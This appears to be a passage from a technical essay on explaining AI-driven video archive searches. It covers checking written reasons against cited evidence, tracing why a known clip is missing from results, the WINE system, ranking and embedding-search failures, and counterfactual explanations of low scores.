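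An archive can plant its own cues. For example, it could take 50 clips that the system correctly leaves unflagged and add the note "possible loading" to their records. If the system then flags 30 of them and mentions the note in 6 of its reasons, the other 24 reasons omit something that changed the decision. This method tests only cues that somebody thought of. An omission also doesn't show that the model concealed anything, because it may not have recognised the cue as a separate thing to report.

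The erasure check for maps and snippets also works for written reasons. Software removes the evidence that the text cites and runs the classifier again. Written reasons usually cite several pieces of evidence, so the software needs to remove them together as well as separately.

Testing a written reason requires altering the material it mentions. Pulakurthi and colleagues instead altered a random 20% of the tags that X-CoT reads, and the share of searches that ranked the right video first fell from 33.7% to 32.3%. That drop shows how well the system tolerates bad tags, but it doesn't test the reasons.

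Researchers can also edit the reasoning a model writes before it answers and see whether the answer changes. Balasubramanian and colleagues avoided this because the edited text may be unlike anything the model would write. Rahimiakbar and colleagues found that replacing misled reasoning with sound reasoning can correct an answer, but merely suggesting the right answer sometimes worked better. The improvement therefore may not come from the reasoning.

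### Checking each claim against the archive

These tests show how far to trust a system's reasons in general. An analyst also needs to know whether the particular reason she is reading is true.

Hendricks and colleagues' 2018 system, funded by the DARPA programme, was an early attempt to check automatically whether a written reason matches the image. It generated 100 candidate sentences about a bird and split them into phrases such as "red beak" and "black face". A second model found the part of the image that best matched each phrase, and a third, the critic, scored how well the phrases and regions fitted together. The system then chose the highest-scoring sentence that was also fluent. To train the critic, the researchers made wrong sentences by changing one detail, such as "yellow belly" to "yellow beak".

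People then judged the chosen sentences for 2,000 images. The share of sentences with every phrase correct rose from 52% to 62%, so more than a third still had an error. In one of these, the critic accepted "red beak" for a bird with a black beak that was holding a red fruit.

The system was better at finding errors than at correcting them. On a set of captions, some with one wrong word, it correctly judged whether a caption was right 87% of the time, found the wrong word 74% of the time and supplied the right one 50% of the time. It therefore seems safer for software to mark a doubtful claim than to rewrite it.

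For an archive, a practical procedure has four steps:

1. The language model writes one observation per line and gives each a pointer to a time, a region of the frame or a line in a record. It lists any inferences separately.
2. Software follows each pointer. A different model searches the footage for the object, and ordinary text matching checks the records and transcripts.
3. The display marks each claim as found, not found or impossible to check.
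4. If the analyst doubts the flag, the software removes each cited piece of evidence and scores the clip again.

The truck clip with a gate log and a radio transcript scored 0.85, above the threshold of 0.6. Suppose the language model gives five reasons for the flag, and one of them is invented.

| Claim | Pointer | Result of the check | Score without this evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A truck is at the loading bay | Whole clip, left of frame | Found | 0.40 |
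| Two people are carrying boxes | Seconds 20 to 40, centre | Found | 0.57 |
| A forklift is lifting a pallet | Second 35, right of frame | **Not found** | 0.84 |
| A vehicle entered at the same hour | Gate log, line 212 | Found | 0.50 |
| Someone says "nearly full" | Radio transcript, second 44 | Found | 0.70 |

The analyst plays second 35 and sees a stack of pallets but no forklift. Blurring that area barely changes the score, so the flag did not depend on it. If the score had fallen to 0.50, the system would have been responding to something there that was wrongly called a forklift, and she would have had a reason to doubt the flag. Software that deleted failed claims would hide this from her.

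The two kinds of check can disagree. The words "nearly full" really are in the transcript, but the flag didn't depend on them.

The software must also be able to report that it found nothing. A model that looks for the best match always returns one, even for an object that isn't there. Hendricks and colleagues' system drew a box for a "blue backpack" near the shoulder of a man who had no backpack. The sentence's low score, 0.22 against 0.98 for the correct version, revealed the error. A display that showed only the box would have made the false claim look better supported.

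Even a good checker will make mistakes that analysts notice. If it judges each claim correctly 87% of the time and its errors are independent, it will misjudge at least one claim in about half of all five-claim explanations. Finding the people and the boxes also doesn't confirm that the people are loading the truck rather than unloading it.

The procedure also cannot check a claim that the language model left out. If the model relied on the word "loading" in the clip's file name but didn't mention it, the other claims could all still pass.

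## Tracing why a known item is missing from the results

An analyst remembers a clip of a truck being loaded at Gate 4, but her search doesn't return it. Saliency maps, recountings and written reasons are little help, because they start from an item the system flagged. What she does have is a particular clip, and software can follow it through the system to see where it dropped out. (Misses that nobody has noticed need another approach, because there is no item to follow.)

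A step other than the classifier may have removed the clip, and this is usually easier to find out than why the classifier gave it a low score.

### Six checks, in order

In *Why-Not Questions & Explanations for Collaborative Filtering*, Stratigi, Tzompanaki and Stefanidis describe a sequence of checks for explaining why a film was not recommended. They check whether the film is in the database, then whether it lost a tie, then whether it ranked just past the end of the list, and only then examine people's ratings. An archive needs different checks because its items go through more steps.

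| Check | Test | What the analyst should see if the clip fails | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it in the archive? | Look up the camera and time in the catalogue, including failed and unfinished copies | "The archive has no footage from Camera 12 after 23:00 on 14 March." | Find the disk and load it |
| Did the system process it? | Confirm that every step finished, and find the clip that contains the right moment | "The archive has this file, but the software could not read it, so no search can find it." | Convert the file and process it again |
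| Did a filter remove it? | Apply the date, place and source filters one at a time | "Your date filter removed this clip, which is dated 15 March." | Correct the record or change the filter |
| Does the system have a detector for it? | Compare the query with the list of detectors | "This system has no forklift detector." | Use another term, search by embedding or train a detector |
| Did it score or rank too low? | Score the clip and compare it with the threshold or the last clip shown | "This clip ranked 420th. The search shows the first 300." | Show more results or lower the threshold |
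| Did the system hide it as a duplicate? | Look up the clip's group and the clip that represents it | "The system treats this clip as a copy of the one before it." | Open the group or change the rule |

Each message includes the setting and its value, so the analyst can tell whether the system worked as intended. If the message were only "No results found", the analyst couldn't tell which of the six failures had occurred.

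If a filter removed the clip before scoring, the system has no score for it and has to calculate one. It should use the version of the classifier that ran the original search, because a later version could score the clip differently. If the score is too low, the system needs other methods to explain what in the clip kept it low.

The detector check works differently for embedding search, which returns scores for almost any query, even if the model can't recognize what the query describes. Archive staff could instead run the query on a few clips known to show a forklift. If those rank no higher than other clips, the model probably can't be used to find forklifts.

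Access restrictions need more care, because telling an analyst that they aren't cleared to see a particular clip would confirm that the clip exists. Putting the same general notice on every search, with the name of someone who can check, is safer.

### A clip with two causes

Suppose the camera at Gate 4 filmed a truck being loaded at 23:52 on 14 March, and an analyst searched for truck loadings on that date. The clip is in the catalogue and the system processed it without errors. However, the date filter uses the date software copied the file, 15 March, so it removed the clip from the results.

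The analyst switches the filter to the recording date and searches again, but the clip is still missing. The system has detectors for trucks and for carrying, so its vocabulary isn't the problem. The system's outputs for the clip are 0.9 for the truck, 0.7 for carrying and 0.1 for audio. With the earlier weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the clip's score is 0.45 + 0.21 + 0.02 = 0.68, above the threshold of 0.6.

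The last check reveals the second cause. The previous clip, from 23:51, shows the same truck in the same yard, and the two pictures are identical apart from two small figures with boxes. The system keeps only the first clip in each group of near-duplicates and removes the rest before scoring. The first clip shows a parked truck and scores only 0.50, so the search returns neither clip. A better rule would be to score every clip in the group and show the highest-scoring one.

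Fixing either problem alone would not have returned the clip. A diagnosis based only on the first failure is therefore true but incomplete, and an analyst who acts on it may conclude that it was wrong. Stratigi and colleagues' procedure has this weakness because it stops as soon as one of its general checks finds a cause. Software can avoid this by trying every combination of rules on the missing clip, and three filters, a threshold and a duplicate rule give only 32.

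### Which operation, which data and which query

Database researchers call this the why-not problem. They use "provenance" for the record of how a result was derived from the data, and "why-not provenance" for an explanation of why a result is missing. *To not miss the forest for the trees* (Diestelkämper, Lee and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of explanation: the operation that removed the result, the absent data that would have produced it, and a changed query that would return it.

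To find the operation that removed an item, software starts with the data that could have produced the missing answer and follows it through the query. Diestelkämper and colleagues give the example of a query for cities where someone has worked since 2019, whose results omit New York. The only entry for New York is Sue's, from 2018. It passes the first operation, which unpacks the lists of addresses, but the next operation, which keeps only entries from 2019 or later, removes it.

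That explanation may be wrong, because each person in the table has two lists of addresses and the analyst may have mistaken which one contains work addresses. If so, the query has to read the other list, and its date limit has to change too, because that list has no recent New York entry either. Tracing Sue's entry can't reveal this, because the trace covers only the list the query reads.

The clip from Gate 4 has a similar problem. A trace would correctly show that the date filter excluded it, and the analyst could extend her search to 15 March so that the clip passes the filter. But the filter would still use the wrong date for every other clip.

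Diestelkämper and colleagues look for repairs that change as few operations as possible and have the fewest side effects on the other results. Finding the best repairs exactly is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case, so they use an approximate method. The problem is hard partly because each operation can be changed in many ways. It is much easier to find only which of an archive's five rules to switch off.

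*Answering why-not questions on semantic multimedia queries* (2018) applied the idea to collections of media linked to descriptive data. It traces a missing item to the pattern of links the query required, a filter, or a function that processes the media. An archive could likewise distinguish whether a missing record, a date filter or a visual classifier caused an omission.

*Answering Why-Not Questions on Preference Queries* (He, 2015) reviews examples of the other two kinds of explanation. In one, a user asks why Peter isn't listed as John's friend, and the answer is that the table would need a row linking them. Such an answer can help archive staff decide what to look for, such as a missing page of the gate log. It doesn't show that the record ever existed, so nobody should add one just to make the search work.

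In another example, a query for basketball players with at most 30 blocks and 150 steals returns player A but not player B. Raising the limits to 35 and 200 returns B, but also player D. Adding a limit on the year removes D but makes the query more complicated. Loosening an archive search to recover one clip involves the same choice between extra results and a more complicated query, so the system should show the analyst how many other clips the change would add.

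When a search returns nothing, a simpler repair is to show the largest parts of the query that still return results, as Baid, Sun and colleagues (2015) do for developers in *On Debugging Non-Answers in Keyword Search Systems*. If "truck, Gate 4, night" finds nothing but "truck, Gate 4" and "truck, night" both find clips, the archive has trucks at that gate and trucks at night, but no clip that matches both.

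### One reason for many missing items

An analyst may also ask why a search returned nothing from the east yard. Tracing 500 clips separately would give her 500 answers, many of them the same.

ten Cate, Civili and colleagues (2015), in *High-Level Why-Not Explanations using Ontologies*, find one general answer with an ontology, which is a set of categories and the relationships between them. In their example, a query returns pairs of cities connected by train with one change. A user asks why Amsterdam and New York aren't among them. "A Dutch city and an East Coast city" is an explanation because it covers the missing pair and none of the pairs in the results. "A European city and a US city" also meets both conditions and covers more pairs, so it is better. The method looks for explanations that can't be made any more general.

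Another example in the paper is a headset missing from the stock of a San Francisco store. The explanation might be that no store in the city, or even in all of California, has any Bluetooth headsets. For an archive, "no night footage from the east yard is in the results" would be more useful than a list of file names.

The pattern these explanations describe may be a coincidence. The system in the hypothetical truck search flagged 1,158 of 100,000 clips, or about 1.2%. At that rate, a category of 20 randomly chosen clips would have no flags about 79% of the time, but a category of 400 would have none only about 1% of the time. The archive should report the category's size and then run the six checks on a few of its clips.

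*Approximate Summaries for Why and Why-not Provenance* (Lee, Ludäscher and Glavic, 2020) shows how quickly complete explanations become unmanageable. In its example, an analyst with a table of six Airbnb listings in Seattle asks why no shared rooms were available in Queen Anne on 9 November 2016. One way to answer is to list every combination of values that could have produced such a room and show that each one failed. The table has 6 names, 6 listing numbers, 3 property types, 5 neighbourhoods and 4 prices, so there are 6 × 6 × 3 × 5 × 4 = 2,160 failed derivations, compared with about 15 trillion for the full dataset.

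Explaining a single missing result isn't enough. Listing 8403 may have been unavailable at $130, but the analyst would still wonder about other prices and listings. The table is small because the shared rooms in apartments were unavailable that day and the other listings in the area had no shared rooms.

Lee and colleagues' method searches for a few patterns that are specific but still cover many failures. One such pattern, that shared rooms in Queen Anne apartments were unavailable at any price on that date, covers about 12.8% of the failures in the full dataset. The method works from a random sample because listing every failure first would be impossible.

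An archive can summarise its checks in the same way. For the 500 missing clips, it might report that 310 were excluded only because they have no recording date, 120 only because they scored below the threshold, and 70 for both reasons. The analyst would then know that correcting the dates could return at most 310 clips, because the other 70 without dates would still score too low.

### WINE's three answers

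In image search, the classic system for answering why-not questions is WINE, the "Why-Not questIon aNswering Engine". Bhowmick, Sun and Truong designed it (*Why Not, WINE?*, 2013) for collections like Flickr, where people search for photographs by tags that others have added. After a disappointing search, the user enters a "why-not tag" for what she expected to see. This tag gives the system the foil, which the IBM practitioners' explanation tools usually lacked.

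Let *R*(*Q*) be all the results of query *Q*, *R*ₘ(*Q*) the top *m*, and *R*(*t*) the images with the why-not tag *t*. The user wants at least a share α of the top results to have the tag. The system has something to explain when

|*R*(*t*) ∩ *R*ₘ(*Q*)| / |*R*ₘ(*Q*)| < α.

In most of the experiments, *m* was 50 and α was 0.2, so the condition held when fewer than ten of the first 50 images had the tag. WINE's answer depends on how many tagged images are in the full results and in the whole collection.

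| Situation | Answer | Example query and why-not tag | Tagged images in results | Tagged images in collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than ten in the results, but ranked too low | Reorder the results | "Rome", Colosseum | 18 | 20 |
| Ten or fewer in the results, but more in the collection, and the query has several tags | Relax the query | "lake Hangzhou Zhejiang China", lake | 0 | 4,336 |
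| Neither of the above | Substitute a related tag | "pyramid", Mesoamerica | 4 | 9 |

The first Colosseum picture was 217th of 909 results for "Rome", and few people would look that far. Adding "Colosseum" to the query would bring it up but lose the city's other landmarks. WINE instead gives each image *d* a new score,

(1 − θ) × rel(*d*, *Q*) + θ × rel(*d*, *t*),

where rel measures how relevant the image is to the query or the tag. WINE sets θ just high enough for the tenth Colosseum picture to match or beat the fortieth picture of anything else. Suppose the fortieth picture has a relevance of 0.6 to "Rome", and the tenth Colosseum picture has 0.2 to "Rome" and 0.4 to "Colosseum". WINE sets θ to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.6. The Colosseum picture then scores 0.08 + 0.24 = 0.32, and the other scores 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

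The second example is a search for pictures of Xi Hu, a lake in the Chinese province of Zhejiang. It returned nothing because none of the pictures of the lake had the tag "Zhejiang". A user couldn't be expected to know that, since the lake really is in Zhejiang. WINE suggested removing the tag, which produced eight results, all tagged "lake". Searching for "lake" alone would have returned over 4,000 pictures, many of them irrelevant. (The formal condition requires at least one result, so it doesn't strictly cover this search, but WINE's counts still work.)

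To decide which tag to remove, WINE calculates how many more relevant images the search would find without it. For example, if an archive has 4,000 equally relevant truck images, 3,000 might have the tag "gate" and 20 the tag "dock". The ratio of all truck images to those with the tag is 1.3 for "gate" and 200 for "dock", so WINE removes "dock". For a set of several tags, WINE compares the total relevance of the images that have the whole set with the average total after dropping one tag.

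Only nine pictures in the collection had the tag "Mesoamerica", too few to learn which other tags are related to it. WINE therefore used links between Wikipedia articles to find a tag close to "Mesoamerica", related to the query and common enough in the collection. It suggested "pyramid maya", which returned 27 pictures. A later demonstration paper, *Why Not, WINE?* (2014), adds a fourth response, a message that the system can't interpret the question, for tags that match nothing in the collection or Wikipedia. It also describes the information given with each suggestion, such as the number of results the new query would return.

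Bhowmick and colleagues tested WINE on 269,648 Flickr images. Fourteen student volunteers looked at the results of more than 500 random queries and entered why-not tags for 114 of them, producing 125 query-tag pairs. WINE reordered the results for 60 pairs, relaxed the query for 36 and substituted a tag for 29. In almost half the cases, the system had found enough of the expected images but ranked them too low, so it makes sense to check the rest of an archive's results list before concluding that the classifier missed an item.

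The researchers reported results for only 30 pairs, ten for each answer, and measured the share of the first 50 images that the volunteers judged relevant. Reordering raised this share or left it unchanged in all ten cases. Relaxing the query raised it substantially in most cases, and substitution did so in six of ten. Three substitutions made little difference, and one, for Picasso, lowered the share by 6% because the collection had few suitable pictures.

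The 30 pairs can't show how well WINE usually works, because the researchers chose them partly because the volunteers weren't very satisfied with the original results. WINE generally did better than two methods that expand a query automatically, but neither method had the why-not tag, which the volunteers considered when they judged relevance. The test also didn't measure whether people understood the explanations.

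An archive's automatic labels can have gaps, like Flickr's tags. If its software labels trucks at the depot but never labels the depot itself, a search for both labels will find nothing, and the analyst needs to know which one to drop.

### Ranked lists and recommendations

In a ranked-search example from He, a traveller asks for the top three hotels in Paris by price, distance and rating, and doesn't see the Hilton. She could ask for a longer list or change how much each factor counts.

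He's method looks for the combination of these changes with the smallest penalty. If the original list had *k* items, the missing item ranked *r*, and the original weights were *w*ᵢ, the penalty is

λₖ × Δ*k* / (*r* − *k*) + λ*w* × Δ*w* / √(1 + Σ*w*ᵢ²),

where Δ*k* is the increase in the length of the list, Δ*w* is the distance between the old and new weights, and the two λ values express which change the user would rather avoid. By default, both are 0.5.

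Suppose a truck clip ranks 420th and the search shows 300. Extending the list to 420 has a penalty of 0.5 × 120 / 120 = 0.5. Changing the weights from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives a Δ*w* of 0.14 and a penalty of about 0.06. If that change moves the clip into the first 300, the method will choose the new weights over the longer list. Finding the best combination of weights and list length exactly is slow, so the researcher He tests a sample of possible weights.

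The option with the smaller penalty isn't necessarily better for the analyst, because the penalty doesn't count the other clips that enter or leave the list. New weights can push out good clips to make room for one she already knows about, while a longer list keeps everything she had. Changing the weights makes sense only if she has a reason to think they were wrong, such as a broken microphone that made the audio score useless.

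Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Answering why-not questions on spatial keyword top-k queries*, revise searches that rank items by both keywords and distance from a place. Their method could suit an archive in which a clip comes from the right gate but has a poor description.

Stratigi and colleagues studied a recommender that predicts a person's opinion of a film from the ratings of users with similar tastes, whom they call peers. They distinguish between asking why a film is missing and why it ranks too low, and between asking about one film and about a group. The user can also ask for a comparison, such as why there are thrillers but no comedies.

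The researchers tested their method on films that didn't appear in the recommendations. For users with about 50 ratings each, more than half of these films with around 2,000 ratings were missing because no peer had rated them. For films with around 8,000 ratings, more than 95% of the explanations used the peers' actual ratings. When no peer had rated a film, lowering the required similarity between users from 0.8 by an average of less than 0.04 let the system predict a score, though not necessarily a high one.

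An archive that recommends clips because similar analysts opened them would have the same problem with clips that nobody has opened. The display should distinguish clips that no analyst has viewed from clips that analysts viewed and rejected, because these are very different reasons for an omission. According to *Explaining Group Recommendations via Counterfactuals* (2026), later research extended why-not explanations to graph-based recommenders, which represent users and items as a network.

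### When the search uses embeddings

The methods above attribute an omission to a named cause, such as a filter, a tag, a weight or a missing rating. An embedding search compares the whole query at once, so there is no separate term to remove, but analysts can still check several causes.

First, the search may never have compared the clip with the query. Comparing every embedding is slow, so large systems use an index to search only part of the collection. *Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo* (2026) points out that the most widely used methods of this kind offer no guarantee about what they return. Researchers judge them by the share of the true top results they find. One common design divides the embeddings into lists and searches only some of the lists. *Recast* (2026) notes that later steps can't recover a close match from a list the system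 didn't select.

Calculating the missing clip's similarity to the query directly shows whether the index wrongly left it out. If the missing clip scores 0.34 and the last clip shown scores 0.31, the missing clip belonged in the results and the index failed to return it. The analyst should see "This clip matched well enough, but the fast search skipped it", and searching more lists or the whole collection will fix the problem. If the missing clip scores only 0.22, the index isn't the main problem.

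Many systems also use one model to choose candidates and another to re-rank them, as X-CoT does with its 20 videos. *Association Is Not Similarity* (2026) examined 50 questions for which neither ordinary embedding search nor its own re-ranking method found all the necessary text passages. In about 40% of them, at least one passage was outside the first 100 candidates, so re-ranking could not have helped. In another 30%, the passages were among the candidates, but the method couldn't rank them high enough. The rest involved popular subjects with many similar passages. An archive should therefore check whether the clip was a candidate before explaining the re-ranking model's choice.

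Embedding search is also badly suited to some kinds of query. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) tested searches of documents with thousands of similar numbers. When the answer was one figure from a table, embedding search scored 12.5% and READ, the paper's own system, scored 70.8%. Embedding search did comparatively well when words rather than digits identified the answer. If an analyst can't find a gate log entry by its number plate, she should try an exact text search before she changes her description of the truck.

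Sometimes no query can return the right combination of items. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) proves that for embeddings of any fixed length, some collections contain sets of documents that can never be the top results together. A simple case is three items at positions 1, 2 and 3 on a line. The two items closest to a query can be 1 and 2 or 2 and 3, but never 1 and 3, because item 2 is always closer to the query than at least one of the others. Real embeddings have far more dimensions, so they allow many more combinations. The proof doesn't show which combinations will fail, and it covers only systems with one embedding per item. If an analyst wants two very different kinds of clip, running two searches and merging the results avoids the problem.

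If none of these causes applies, the analyst can test the wording of her query by having software remove one word or phrase at a time, recompute the query's embedding and record the missing clip's rank. Suppose the clip ranks 2,400th for "men loading a red truck at night", 2,100th without "red" and 180th without "at night". The phrase "at night" kept its rank low, perhaps because floodlights made the yard look like daytime. This test resembles query relaxation in WINE, where a missing tag excludes an image completely. The result here is less definite because removing a phrase can also change how the model interprets the remaining words.

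*Xetrieval* (2026) tries to explain the similarity score itself. It first produces descriptions of different aspects of a document, such as its central message or possible uses, and then breaks the embeddings down into features that people can interpret. An archive could compare these features for the missing item and a returned item. The comparison might show that the returned item matched on "vehicle at night" and the missing one didn't, but the analyst would still have to work out how to change her query to retrieve the missing item.

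## Explaining why an item scored too low

If the checks show that a missing clip is in the archive and passed every filter but scored below the threshold, the analyst will want to know why it scored so low. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the item that would raise its score to the threshold. Liao and colleagues call the question of what would have to change "How to be that".

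### The smallest change that is enough

For example, a system with a threshold of 0.50 might add the weighted outputs of three detectors and give a clip of a truck at a loading bay a score of 0.44.

| Detector | Output | Weight | Contribution | Output needed if the others stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 1.05 (impossible) |
| Person carrying something | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
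| Open tailgate | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

The clip is 0.06 short. If *s* is the score, τ the threshold and *w*ᵢ the weight of detector *i*, that detector's output has to rise by

Δᵢ = (τ − *s*) / *w*ᵢ.

To make up the missing 0.06 on its own, the carrying detector's output would have to rise by 0.06 / 0.4 = 0.15, or the tailgate detector's by 0.06 / 0.2 = 0.30. The truck detector's output would also have to rise by 0.15, but it can't exceed 1, so even a perfect truck detection would bring the score only to 0.48.

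A list of contributions would put the truck first, which doesn't explain why the system left the clip out. It would also rank carrying and the tailgate equally, at 0.04 each, although the carrying score would need to rise only half as much for the clip to be flagged. A better message would be "This clip scored 0.44 and needed 0.50. The system would have flagged it with stronger evidence of a person carrying something (scored 0.1, needed 0.25) or of an open tailgate (scored 0.2, needed 0.50)."

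The smallest change depends on how the software measures size. By straight-line distance, it raises all three outputs slightly, to about 0.97, 0.17 and 0.23. Its length is 0.10, compared with 0.15 for raising carrying alone, but an analyst can't do much with three tiny adjustments. If the software adds up the sizes of the separate changes, no change is smaller than raising carrying alone. Many methods include a penalty on this sum because it favours changing few things.

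The arithmetic is easy here because every input is named. When a neural network scores the picture directly, the software has to find a change to the picture that would raise its score.

### Borrowing regions from a flagged image

One way to explain a low score is to replace parts of the image with parts of another that did get the expected result, until the classifier's decision changes. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) tests this mainly on a classifier of 200 bird species, which represents each picture as a 7 × 7 grid of cells, each holding 512 numbers. The software tries replacing each cell of the first picture with each cell of the second, 2,401 swaps in all, and keeps the swap that most raises the score for the expected species. It repeats the search until that species scores highest.

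In symbols, the altered grid is

*f*(*I*\*) = (1 − *a*) ∘ *f*(*I*) + *a* ∘ *P* *f*(*I*′),

where *f*(*I*) and *f*(*I*′) are the two grids, *P* rearranges the cells of the second, and *a* is 1 for each cell the software replaces and 0 for the rest. The aim is to have as few 1s as possible, although taking the best swap each time doesn't guarantee the minimum.

The system showed why it hadn't classified a crested auklet as a red-faced cormorant by marking the beaks of both birds. Changing the decision took an average of 7.4 swaps when the researchers chose the other species at random, and 5.3 when they chose a similar one. The explanation also depended on the expected species. The most important cell in the first picture stayed the same 78% of the time when the researchers used different pictures of one expected species, but only 42% of the time when they changed the species. An archive should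 therefore let the analyst choose the comparison, ideally a flagged clip from the same camera.

Some swaps made little sense, such as replacing a bird's head with another bird's long legs. In *Making Heads or Tails*, Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) addressed this by requiring both regions to show the same part, so that a wing replaces a wing, and by drawing on several comparison images. They report explanations 27% more consistent in this respect than a competing method's. For an archive, the restriction could be a problem if the missing evidence is a whole person, because the unflagged frame has no matching part to replace.

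### Pertinent negatives and fault lines

*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) takes from medicine the idea of a pertinent negative, which is something whose absence is necessary for a conclusion. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, but the absence of phlegm and chills points to flu, so phlegm and chills are the pertinent negatives. For an unflagged clip, the conclusion is "not flagged", and the pertinent negatives are the missing things that would have got it flagged.

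To find them, the software looks for an addition δ to the item *x* that minimises

*c* · *L*(*x* + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖*x* + δ − AE(*x* + δ)‖₂².

The first term, *L*, is high while the classifier keeps its original decision. The next two terms penalise large additions, and the ‖δ‖₁ term favours changing few features. AE is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild normal examples. It rebuilds unusual images badly, so the last term discourages unrealistic additions. For a handwritten 3, the method found that adding a short line at the top would make the classifier read it as a 5.

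The method also worked on records, which matter in a mixed archive. Dhurandhar and colleagues applied it to a network that rated the fraud risk of a large company's invoices. One invoice was high-risk because of its amount, a risky type of goods and a vendor with no street address. The vendor also lacked the pertinent negatives, which were registration with the company and a business identification number. An analyst can easily look up either one. Experts reviewed the explanations for 45 invoices and accepted 94.7% of the pertinent negatives, which shows that the reasons were plausible. To check the network itself, the researchers added the pertinent negatives to the inputs, and the decision changed every time.

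Pertinent negatives work best when the alternatives are similar. As Dhurandhar and colleagues point out, a microwave lacks so many features of an aeroplane that listing them would overwhelm the user. Photographs are also harder than digits or records, because it isn't clear what "adding" a feature means. For a digit on a black background, any bright pixel is an addition, but a black area in a photograph of a yard at night might be a shadow or a truck.

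Fault lines describe the change as named concepts to add or remove. In the main example in *CX-ToM* (Akula, Wang and colleagues, 2021), changing a classifier's answer from "goat" to "sheep" requires adding wool and removing the beard and horns. In an archive, a clip might score low because it shows a forklift, which the classifier associates with warehouse maintenance, and a search for additions alone would miss this.

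The software collects the regions that most affected the classifier's decisions on its training images, then groups similar regions into concepts. It measures how much each concept matters to each class and looks for the smallest set of concepts that would change the answer. It makes these changes to the network's internal numbers, not to the picture, so nobody can check by eye whether the result makes sense.

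In the researchers' own test, non-experts who had studied fault lines scored 69% on a measure of how well they could predict the classifier's output, compared with 51% for those who had studied region swaps or pertinent negatives. However, each group had only 12 people, and the researchers had removed noisy concepts and fault lines by hand because they couldn't find an automatic way to do it. Manual removal wouldn't be feasible for an archive with thousands of concepts. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) criticises an earlier version for not ensuring that the suggested changes were valid, and adds constraints to ensure that they are. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) continues research on the approach, using automatically extracted concepts to explain choices between two classes.

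### Generating the altered image

Software can also generate a picture that would have scored high enough, instead of borrowing regions or naming concepts. Most recent methods use diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic images in many small steps. According to *FiRe* (2026), DiME introduced the basic technique of steering each step towards a higher score for the expected class. The analyst would see her own frame with, say, a person and a box added beside the truck.

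Early visual counterfactual methods tended to change the whole picture, which made it hard to tell which change mattered. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, allow changes only in a chosen region, so an analyst could ask whether any change at the tailgate would have raised the score enough. *MaskDiME* (2026) finds the region automatically from the classifier's gradients and needs no extra training. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, let users switch named concepts on and off. They also point out that earlier methods are fragile because they depend on an additional classifier that has to work on noisy images.

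An archive's score is a number rather than a class, and *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) extends counterfactuals to numeric outputs. They may still work less well when the evidence is small, such as a box in a wide shot of a yard. In a preliminary study of chest X-rays, *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025) reports better results for large abnormalities, such as an enlarged heart, than for smaller ones. These methods also alter single images, so they can add a box to a frame but can't show somebody loading it.

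Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*. A generative model is itself a black box, so a change in the picture may reflect what the generator has learned to draw rather than what the classifier needed to give a higher score. If the generator adds a person in a yellow vest, the analyst can't tell whether the vest affected the score.

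Their alternative edits the scan's pixels directly, without a generator. For a brain scan that the classifier labelled "no tumour", the software finds the most similar scan labelled "tumour" and takes the pixel values responsible for that label. It then moves the pixels in a small patch of the first scan towards those values, one step at a time, until the label changes. If that fails, it tries a larger patch, and if nothing works within a set distance from the original, it reports no answer. A doctor can choose where to put the patch.

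The researchers applied this to all the negative results in two collections, 560 brain scans and 277 pictures of skin. They didn't separate correct results from misses, because a doctor wouldn't know which were which. They report that the altered images stayed closer to the originals than those from generative methods. The patch doesn't have to look like a tumour. If a meaningless grey smudge changes the label, the classifier has a flaw. Seeing this is useful to someone auditing the classifier but may confuse an analyst who expected to see what a loading looks like.

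### When the reason is an absence

A saliency map can't highlight something that isn't in the picture, but *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) shows that image classifiers also use what is absent. To recognise an Irish setter, a network can use the dog's own snout and feet, and also the absence of a snout typical of other breeds. The paper defines a unit in the network as encoding the absence of a concept if adding that concept to the image lowers the unit's output. Region swaps don't isolate this effect, because each swap removes one thing as it adds another.

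Their remedy is to make the map on different images. When the "Irish setter" score is mapped on pictures of spaniels, the spaniels' snouts get negative values, which shows that the absence of a spaniel's snout counts in favour of "setter". To explain why a clip was omitted, an archive could similarly map the loading score on flagged clips from the same yard. If people with boxes have the highest values there, they are a good candidate for what the unflagged clip lacks. These maps are noisy, so the software should check the result by adding or removing the people and scoring the clip again.

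Systems with named detectors can more easily explain why an item scored too low. A detector for carrying outputs 0.1 even when nobody is in the frame, so the system can report the absence of carrying directly.

Chockler and Halpern give a formal definition of explanation that covers absences as well. It treats each pixel as a variable and considers a set of possible images. A group of pixels, with their current values, explains the classifier's output if it meets three main conditions:

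- **Sufficiency:** giving those pixels those values produces the same output in every image in the set.
- **Necessity:** in every image in the set that has those values and that output, at least one of the pixels belongs to a minimal group whose values would have to change to alter the output.
- **Minimality:** no smaller part of the group meets the other two conditions.

Few explanations work for every image, so a weaker definition gives each explanation a goodness (α, β). Fixing the pixels at the explanation's values produces the output with probability at least β. Among images that already have those pixel values and that output, the necessity condition holds with probability at least α.

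For "no tumour", sufficiency means that fixing the chosen pixels almost always gives "no tumour", and necessity means that changing some of them, perhaps along with other pixels, would give "tumour". Because tumours are rare, almost every scan in the general population gets "no tumour" anyway, so a single pixel can have a high α and β without explaining anything.

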